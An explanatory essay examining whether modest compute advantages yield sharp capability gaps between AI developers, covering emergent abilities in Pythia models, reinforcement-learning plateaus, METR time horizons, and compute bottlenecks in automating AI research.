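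None of this was visible in the loss on the training text. The distribution of that loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, while loss on MMLU questions formed clusters. Two developers could therefore have models with the same overall loss even though only one of the models has a given skill.

### Where the model looks

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when its performance jumps. The study used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds. EleutherAI had saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of the model from every run, most 1,000 training steps apart.

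One task was to complete a repeated string. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should predict 9. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present if 9 was the model's most likely next token. They tested the final checkpoint first. If it succeeded, they used binary search to find the first checkpoint that did, testing the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. The search works only if a model keeps the ability once it acquires it, which they confirmed.

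All the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but some smaller ones never did, depending on the random seed. Models of the same size learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, 1,000 steps later. For an ability that appears at step 50,000, 1,000 steps are about 2% of the compute used so far, so the transition within a run can take far less than a doubling of compute.

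To find the cause, the researchers looked at the model's attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information the model takes from it. The researchers ran the same text through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's weights with those recorded from the later one and changed nothing else. They repeated this for every head and selected the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the weights of all 16 together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance.

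The earlier model could therefore already do most of the necessary processing, but it was taking information from the wrong places. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their weight almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, and the model needed both heads. Similar changes occurred in three other tasks, including one that involves identifying which of two people receives something. In that task, one head shifted much of its weight from the wrong name to the right one.

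Most of these tests measured the ability to solve a single example of a task, because different examples of the same task became solvable at different times. A score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually.

Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs a model needed to use. In one, the model takes a row of 16 bits and produces a second row, where each output bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned to produce one more bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

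Longer inputs made the search harder. The models could learn every version of the task with rows of 8 bits, but with rows of 32 they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each new bit depended on just one old bit or on all of them. In another task, each cell in a row changes colour according to its neighbours. The initial plateau grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With a nudge towards the right cells, the models again began learning almost immediately, even though the rule was just as complicated.

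The network's design also mattered. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, probably because more heads search in parallel. Adding layers made results worse on the bit task. MLP-Mixer, which uses no attention, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer (the standard design for language models) but did worse on the coloured-cell task.

### Better odds or an earlier date

Together, the experiments suggest that a compute advantage usually makes a model more likely to acquire an ability, or lets it acquire the ability earlier. Suppose the leader's model has a 60% chance of acquiring a skill by the end of training and the follower's has a 40% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, only the leader's model acquires the skill 36% of the time, and only the follower's does 16% of the time. In the remaining cases, both models acquire it or neither does. When only one model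 has the skill, the two differ in kind, but the leader's extra compute only makes its model more likely to be the one that has it.

These models were trained with far less compute than frontier models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Pythia model in the attention study took about 7 × 10^20 operations to train. That is roughly 1/27 of the compute at which GPT-3 began to do three-digit sums, and less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 operations. Baherwani and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. An ability that draws on hundreds of skills could improve gradually, because good luck with some skills would offset bad luck with others. But if finding the right place to look gets harder as inputs get longer, abilities that depend on a few details in a long document may still arrive abruptly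 in large models.

### Learning only from success

After training a model to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve it on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each result with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every result equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that three other methods have the same limitation.

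If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of G independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Chance of a success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that for small p, the chance is close to G times p. Doubling the attempts therefore roughly doubles the number of useful groups, which is a gradual change. *BroRL* (2025) reports that more attempts per problem restarted progress in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving.

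The abruptness comes from feedback, because each success raises p and so makes the next success more frequent. In the simplest case, a model has only two options, one right and one wrong. Ordinary gradient training on the expected reward then raises p at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

where t is the amount of training in arbitrary units. Starting from p = 0.1%, the model needs about 1,000 units to reach 10% and only 27 more to reach 90%, a transition width of 1.03. A follower that can afford half as much training would stop at 0.2%, while the leader is at 90%. This ignores chance and everything that a model can learn from other problems, but it shows how a twofold margin could decide the outcome.

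A model can acquire an ability suddenly after a long period of training with little visible progress. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles adapted from a 2010 computer game, using a programming language they had invented for the purpose. On one family of puzzles, the model had no complete success even with 128 attempts per puzzle, and training with standard GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which improved results a little before progress stopped. When they switched back to rewarding only complete success, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose rapidly to nearly 100%. A developer whose budget ran out 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that the method did not work.

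The model made another jump when trained to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then rose to 70% around step 200. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never achieved a complete success, even with partial credit.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much success a model needs in order to learn a new action. In its artificial world, the result depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with that action. The model kept its old behavior when this number was clearly below about 35 and mastered the action when it was clearly above. Near 35, the outcome depended on chance. If the same figure applied to a model with a 0.1% success rate and groups of 64 attempts, 400 groups would yield about 25 with a success, and 800 would yield about 50. A twofold difference in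 compute would then put two developers on opposite sides of the threshold. But the figure is specific to that world, and the formula behind it failed to predict results for new model sizes.

An advantage in the first stage of training could add to this effect. Under the p^n rule, with Gundlach and his co-authors' exponent of 0.155, doubling compute raises a success rate of 0.01% to 0.026%. In the two-option model of RL, that increase shortens the plateau by a factor of about 2.6. If the leader can also run RL twice as fast, its jump comes in about a fifth of the time. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between existing models, though those models differed in more than compute. On their medium-difficulty puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 had some success and the other models tested had almost none, so only GPT-5 would have given its developer much to reinforce.

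Developers can also avoid the plateau by choosing training problems that range from easy to hard without large gaps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model then makes steady progress, because success on one level makes the next level solvable before progress stops. If there are large gaps, the model stays on a plateau and then jumps. The same pattern appeared in experiments that trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports that adding easier examples was enough to solve a search problem on which several specialised methods had failed.

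Training on easier problems does not always help a model solve harder ones. In *POPE* (2026), mixing in easy problems did not teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve hard ones, because what it learned on the easy problems did not carry over. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of practice puzzles of similar difficulty. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, which also involved finding patterns, but practice at treating colours as binary numbers left the model stuck at a low success rate. A developer with less compute could therefore make the jump first if it had found the right intermediate problems.

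## How do small gains in reliability turn into long tasks completed?

A model that has every skill a job requires can still fail at it if the job is long. Writing a program or running an experiment can take hundreds of steps, and one bad step may ruin the result. A slight improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore let a model complete much longer jobs. If the reliability needed for a valuable job falls between that of two developers' models, a small compute advantage might be the reason only one of them can do it.

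### The horizon formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length of task a model can complete from two assumptions. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability p^H, the rule that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to long answers. Setting p^H equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

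H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon because it halves the error rate. When accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Going from 80% to 90% also halves the error rate, and it roughly doubles the horizon, from three steps to nearly seven.

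Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue against the view that making models larger no longer brings worthwhile gains. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles every year. Accuracy per step then has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% over the next four years. A test of short questions would show progress slowing, even though the length of the tasks the model can complete keeps doubling.

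The same arithmetic also gives discouraging results, because small errors compound over many steps. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." In *Automating AI Research*, Clark applies the arithmetic to AI systems that build their successors, where an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

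### A long task with nothing to work out

To test whether length alone causes failures, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no thought. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), it only had to carry out the steps.

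Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

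The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they did only one of the two. Most of their errors came from having to keep track of the total at the same time. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, and the benefit of added size did not seem to shrink as models grew. But with at most four sizes in a family, the researchers declined to fit a scaling law, so their results don't show how fast errors fall with compute.

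Accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the formula's first assumption. The growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused the drop. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but the loss was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. With more errors in the record, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models.

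They call the second effect self-conditioning. They say it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents, models that act through tools or software. Between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar, though this judgement was subjective.

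Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By the horizon formula, these last two results imply error rates of about 0.05% and 0.01% per step, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step went with a fivefold difference in length. However, the two models differ in much more than training compute.

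Newer models still depend heavily on reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without reasoning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that the model, with reasoning, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much reasoning helps.

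### What a doubling of compute adds

If the error rate per step falls as compute to the power −a, the horizon grows as compute to the power a. The transition width is the same as for long answers under all-or-nothing marking, a factor of 22 in compute if a is 1 and about 480 if a is 0.5. Doubling compute raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 71% if a is 1, and from 50% to 61% if a is 0.5. With a equal to 1, a twofold lead in compute produces a gap in success rates of at most 25 percentage points, which occurs when the leader succeeds 50% of the time and the follower 25%.

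The horizon formula explains why small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible, but as with those answers, making the task longer does not change the width of the threshold.

### METR's flatter curve

METR's measurements test the constant-error assumption on more realistic work, mostly in software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits an S-curve for each AI agent that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, then reads the 50% and 80% horizons off that curve.

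If a model's error rate stays constant throughout a task, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is 3.1 times its 80% horizon, because ln(0.5) is 3.1 times ln(0.8). METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and found an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The ratio is at least 5, so success falls more slowly with task length than a constant error rate predicts. On an S-curve that flat, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on a task from 50% to at most about 64%, compared with 71% under constant error.

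Mythos Preview is not unusual in this respect. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average steepness on the original set of tasks at roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. That steepness also gives a ratio of about 5 between the two horizons.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, had proposed the constant-error model for these data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treated the 50% horizon as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, so that an agent would complete 25% of tasks twice as long. He changed his mind after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

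success = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

where t is the length of the task and τ sets the scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant. If k is below 1, the risk declines as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every model and generally close to 0.6. An agent would then complete about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

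| | Constant error | METR's S-curve, steepness 0.6 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 3.1 | about 5 | about 6.6 |
| Success on a 50% task after the horizon doubles | 71% | 65% | 63% |
| Growth in the horizon that lifts success from 10% to 90% | 22 times | about 160 times | about 170 times |

The declining risk does not necessarily contradict the running-sum experiment, in which errors became more frequent. The Weibull estimate comes from comparing success on short and long tasks, not from recording when an agent goes wrong within a task. Sinha and colleagues also observed the rise in errors in models that could not reason before answering, while METR's agents usually can.

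Measurement error is a bigger problem for anyone comparing two developers. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A thirteenfold interval would hide any difference that a twofold compute advantage is likely to make. METR (2026) also had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

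*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of them relevant to automating AI research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Greater accuracy at each step may not help much with such work, because a model can carry out every step of a bad plan correctly.

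### Sharp tasks and gradual averages

Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and mixing them flattens the curve of average success against task length. Suppose that half of all eight-hour tasks have ten times the error rate of the other half, and that a model completes 50% overall. It then completes about 84% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones. If its error rate halves on both, the average rises to 66%, but success on the harder tasks rises to 41%. Each kind of task follows the constant-error formula exactly, but for the whole set the 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon, rather than the 3.1 times that the formula gives for a single error rate.

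METR's flat curve is compatible with much sharper thresholds on individual tasks. If the average success rate rises from 50% to 64% between two models, the better model could succeed slightly more often on every task, or it could always succeed on 14 tasks in 100 where the other always fails. The second case would matter a great deal to a developer that needed one of those 14 tasks. Running both models many times on each task would distinguish the two cases, but a time horizon can't because it combines results across tasks.

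Even for a single task, though, constant error gives a transition width of at least 22 if a is 1 or less. A sharper threshold needs another cause, such as one essential skill that only the leader's model has acquired.

### Catching mistakes

People finish long projects despite frequent mistakes because they notice most of the mistakes in time. If a model catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only a tenth of them do damage, so its horizon is ten times as long. The transition width stays the same if the share of errors it catches is fixed.

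But error correction can sharpen a threshold as well as move it, because a better model may also be better at catching errors. If the error rate falls as compute to the power −a, and the share of errors that escape notice falls as compute to the power −b, the rate of uncaught errors falls as compute to the power −(a + b). When both exponents are 0.5, the transition width drops from about 480 to 22, and doubling compute raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 71% instead of 61%.

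The running-sum experiments show little sign of this so far. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to check the previous total before continuing, the Gemma3 models did better at first but soon filled the space available for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made new mistakes while checking. The researchers also tried majority voting over several answers. If errors were independent, a vote among three answers would cut an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%, and the horizon would grow more than thirtyfold. In practice, voting helped only marginally, which suggests that a model tends to repeat the same mistake. Extra compute was more useful for step-by-step reasoning, which did much better than voting with the same amount of text.

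A model can find its mistakes more easily in software, because it can run a program and see what breaks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's tasks partly for this reason. METR itself says that very few of its tasks penalise mistakes. Its horizons may therefore overstate the length of task a model can complete when an error is expensive or permanent, as in a money transfer.

In the extreme case, a model would repair its errors as fast as it made them, and the length of a task would stop mattering. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the success curve of AI agents had basically caught up with the human one by Claude Opus 4.5, and that horizons might plausibly become infinite at a finite date. The commenter calls the trend quite noisy, and Ord reports that k changed little as models improved.

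A horizon that grows explosively would also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-minute tasks. If the steepness of its S-curve falls from 0.6 to 0.3, its 50% horizon rises from 13 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, but its success rate on ten-minute tasks rises only from 55% to 77%.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A 50% chance of success is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the work is right. If the error rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could complete tasks of only about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. The true figure is probably lower. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's S-curve does, and that there is not enough data to tell which curve is right. He calls horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain."

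How much a lead matters also depends on the required success rate. Suppose the leader's horizon is twice the follower's. On a task where the leader succeeds 99% of the time, the follower succeeds about 98% of the time under either constant error or METR's S-curve. The follower fails about twice as often, so a customer who accepts at most one failure in 100 will use only the leader's model. The difference in kind comes from the customer's limit on failures, which the follower will also meet once its own horizon has doubled.

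By contrast, some tasks, such as finding a proof, are ones where failures do little harm and a program can recognise a success. If the leader succeeds 10% of the time, the follower succeeds 1% of the time under a constant error rate, but about 6% on METR's curve. At 6%, the follower can make up the difference with roughly twice as many attempts, if it has the resources.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out much of what makes ordinary work messy. If he is right, a lead measured on METR's tasks overstates the lead in useful work.

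### From training compute to horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the missing exponent. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same and compute varies by about four orders of magnitude. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single power law fitted reasonably well, with the horizon growing as training compute to the power 0.454. Doubling the compute makes the horizon about 37% longer.

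If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, a is also 0.454, which is close to the lower of the two values above. The table shows how often the leader completes a task that the follower completes half the time. The last column combines the measured exponent with METR's average S-curve.

| Compute margin | Constant error, a = 1 | Constant error, a = 0.5 | METR's S-curve, exponent 0.454 |
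|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2 times | 71% | 61% | 57% |
| 4 times | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Under the last column's assumptions, raising average success on tasks of a given length from 10% to 90% would take about 70,000 times the compute. The exponent is uncertain because it was estimated from two families of older models. Whitfill and colleagues also saw signs that the exponent declines as compute grows, which would make the leader's advantage even smaller.

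A developer with more chips can also run more experiments and find better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. With the research returns they cite for OpenAI, a lasting twofold advantage in both training and experimental compute would eventually make the leader's horizon about 1.85 times the follower's. If progress also depends on researchers' labour, and both developers have the same amount, the factor falls to about 1.5. Both figures assume the follower learns nothing from the leader's discoveries.

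Their model also assumes that AI labour does not speed up research, and events at Anthropic have cast doubt on that assumption. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

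Horizons now double about every four months, or every 3.6 months according to Faisal. At that pace, the 37% advantage from training compute alone equals less than two months of progress. Adding the advantage from better algorithms brings the lead to between two and three and a half months. These leads would last longer if compute growth slowed. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues projected that a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the trend implied. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of the progress towards it would happen after the slowdown began. Their dates are probably too late, because they started from a doubling time of seven months.

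## Why do the last tasks to be automated matter most in AI research?

As AI agents complete longer tasks, developers can hand over more of the work of building the next model. The automation share is the fraction of this work that AI does without human help. Raising it from zero to half at most doubles the pace of research, but automating the last few percent can add more speed than all the earlier automation combined.

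### The work that stays with people

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as they did. The rest still takes people 100 × (1 − f) days, and the AI's part takes 100 × f/s days. The project gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

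| Automation share | Unlimited AI speed | AI 100 times as fast as people | AI 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 100 | 10 |

If AI completes its tasks instantly, the pace of research depends only on the share of work humans still do. Raising the automated share from 90% to 95% halves the human share and doubles the pace, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. At 100%, no human work is left to slow the research, which is why full automation looks like a threshold.

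The last tasks to be automated matter less when AI is slower. If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of research makes it 9.2 times as fast, and automating the last 1% adds only another 9%. Suppose this last 1% is a single task, such as deciding which results to trust, and only the leader's AI can do it. If AI is ten times as fast as people, the follower's research is only slightly slower than the leader's, but if AI is a thousand times as fast, the follower is limited to 91 times the old pace while the leader reaches 1,000 times.

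Research can also speed up a great deal before automation is complete. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking this possibility.

The effect of a compute margin depends on how the automated share of research rises with compute. As a rough guide, suppose it follows METR's average S-curve and the exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated for time horizons. Doubling compute would then raise a share of 90% to about 92%. If AI speed were unlimited, the leader's research would run at 12.8 times the old pace and the follower's at 10 times. If AI were ten times as fast as people, the figures would be 5.9 and 5.3. Getting from 90% to 99% would take about 450 times the compute. On these assumptions, a twofold margin makes a large difference only if the remaining work consists of a few whole tasks and the leader's AI can do one that the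 follower's can't.

The gap may close faster with time than with more compute. IFP, a US think tank, cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. In practice, people can start other projects while the agents work, and a developer can run many agents at once, so slow AI matters less. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026. But both the agents and the experiments they run need chips.

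### Experiments need chips

An idea for a better training method is worth little until someone has tried it, and trying it means training a model. Economists describe a process with two such inputs by a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

output = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Both equal 1 today. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, more labour helps less and less until experiments hold everything up.

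Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could cause an explosion in its own capabilities, gives an example with ρ = −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited researchers would therefore raise research output at most 32-fold. Doubling the compute for experiments raises that maximum to 64-fold.

| Research labour | Research output | Output with twice the compute for experiments | Gain from doubling compute |
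|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 51% |
| 100 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 18.0 | 73% |
| unlimited | 32 | 64 | 100% |

A compute advantage is worth more when AI labour is abundant. If two developers depend on the same number of human researchers, having twice the compute gives the leader only 40% more output. Once AI labour is abundant, the same advantage doubles the leader's output.

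The leader gets that factor as soon as AI does nearly all of the research. The AI systems doing the research run on chips too, so a developer with twice the chips can have twice the experiments and twice the labour. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of ρ. The pace of progress may rise by less than a factor of two, though, because parallel teams duplicate some of each other's work. A twofold margin in chips therefore gives at most a twofold margin in research pace at a given level of technology. This lead is valuable, but it grows smoothly with the margin. For a sharper effect, better AI would have to speed up research further.

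The ceiling of 32 depends heavily on ρ. With ρ = −0.1 it would be 1,024, and with ρ = −0.5 it would be 4. This parameter is hard to measure, and a difference of a few tenths is enough to turn a research explosion into a modest improvement.

### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this parameter from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It reports the parameter as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour can make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but only up to a point if σ is below 1. In Davidson's example, σ is 0.83.

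Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate how easily compute and research staff can replace each other. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy more compute per employee, and the increase will be larger if the two are easy to substitute. With 27 yearly observations, they compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute became far cheaper over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster than the price ratio. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes and no ceiling exists.

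The second version of the estimate counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford, because a test that was informative for a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a frontier model in 2024. Frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they could not do without them. This version puts the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

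The disagreement over σ greatly affects how much a compute advantage is worth. If labour increases a thousandfold and labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the compute for experiments raises research output by about 1% when σ is 2.58 and by 100% when σ is zero. The increase in Davidson's example is 73%.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data, but accounting for the size of frontier models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

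The data are also weak. The researchers did not know how much compute each company spent on research. They took one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the second estimate most, because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant, leaving no variation in the input whose importance the researchers wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

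The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 under a different calculation of compute costs. The paper describes the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but with equal weights, a value of 0.89 would bring back a ceiling at roughly 300 times today's output.

### Which discoveries need large experiments?

Which of the two versions is right depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If a researcher can learn about a frontier model from a run a thousandth of its size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that their conclusions don't change if that fraction is fixed. But AI that was better than people at extrapolating from small runs would ease the bottleneck.

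Past advances in language models give the pessimists some support. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) sorts these advances by whether they already helped at small scale, and tests several on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale, including a method for keeping numbers inside the network in a stable range, together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer cut it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances requiring large scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

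This could create a threshold, because an algorithm that looks useless or even harmful in small tests might prove useful only in tests that require more compute than most developers have. But the 99% figure comes almost entirely from the transformer and its descendants, so it is close to a single case. Josephson's team also measured only the loss in the first stage of training and left out reinforcement learning, where experiments often use smaller models.

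Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can do fewer frontier-scale runs as that scale grows. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to reveal most of the advances that need scale. That reply supports an advantage for large developers over university laboratories, but little advantage for one large developer over another with half its chips. Both can run tests on a few hundred chips, though the smaller developer can run fewer of them.

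DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence against expecting the developer with the most compute to find the best innovations. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Those figures cover only the final training runs, but Josephson says that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale, and DeepSeek was able to exploit them with far less compute.

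### What developers report about their own research

Most of the evidence on automation comes from the companies that are automating. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into its production software in May. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers this a conservative count because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

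Code is only one part of research, so 80% of the code is not an automation share of 80%. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic calls that almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher writing on LessWrong, explains why. If research needs coding and other work in strict proportion, faster coding cannot raise the amount of code beyond a fixed limit. For people who used to spend half their time on other work, the limit is a factor of two. An eightfold rise suggests that much of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. (Kwa adds that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.)

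Anthropic gives an example of such work from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The company also reports the slowdown that Amdahl's law predicts. People can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.

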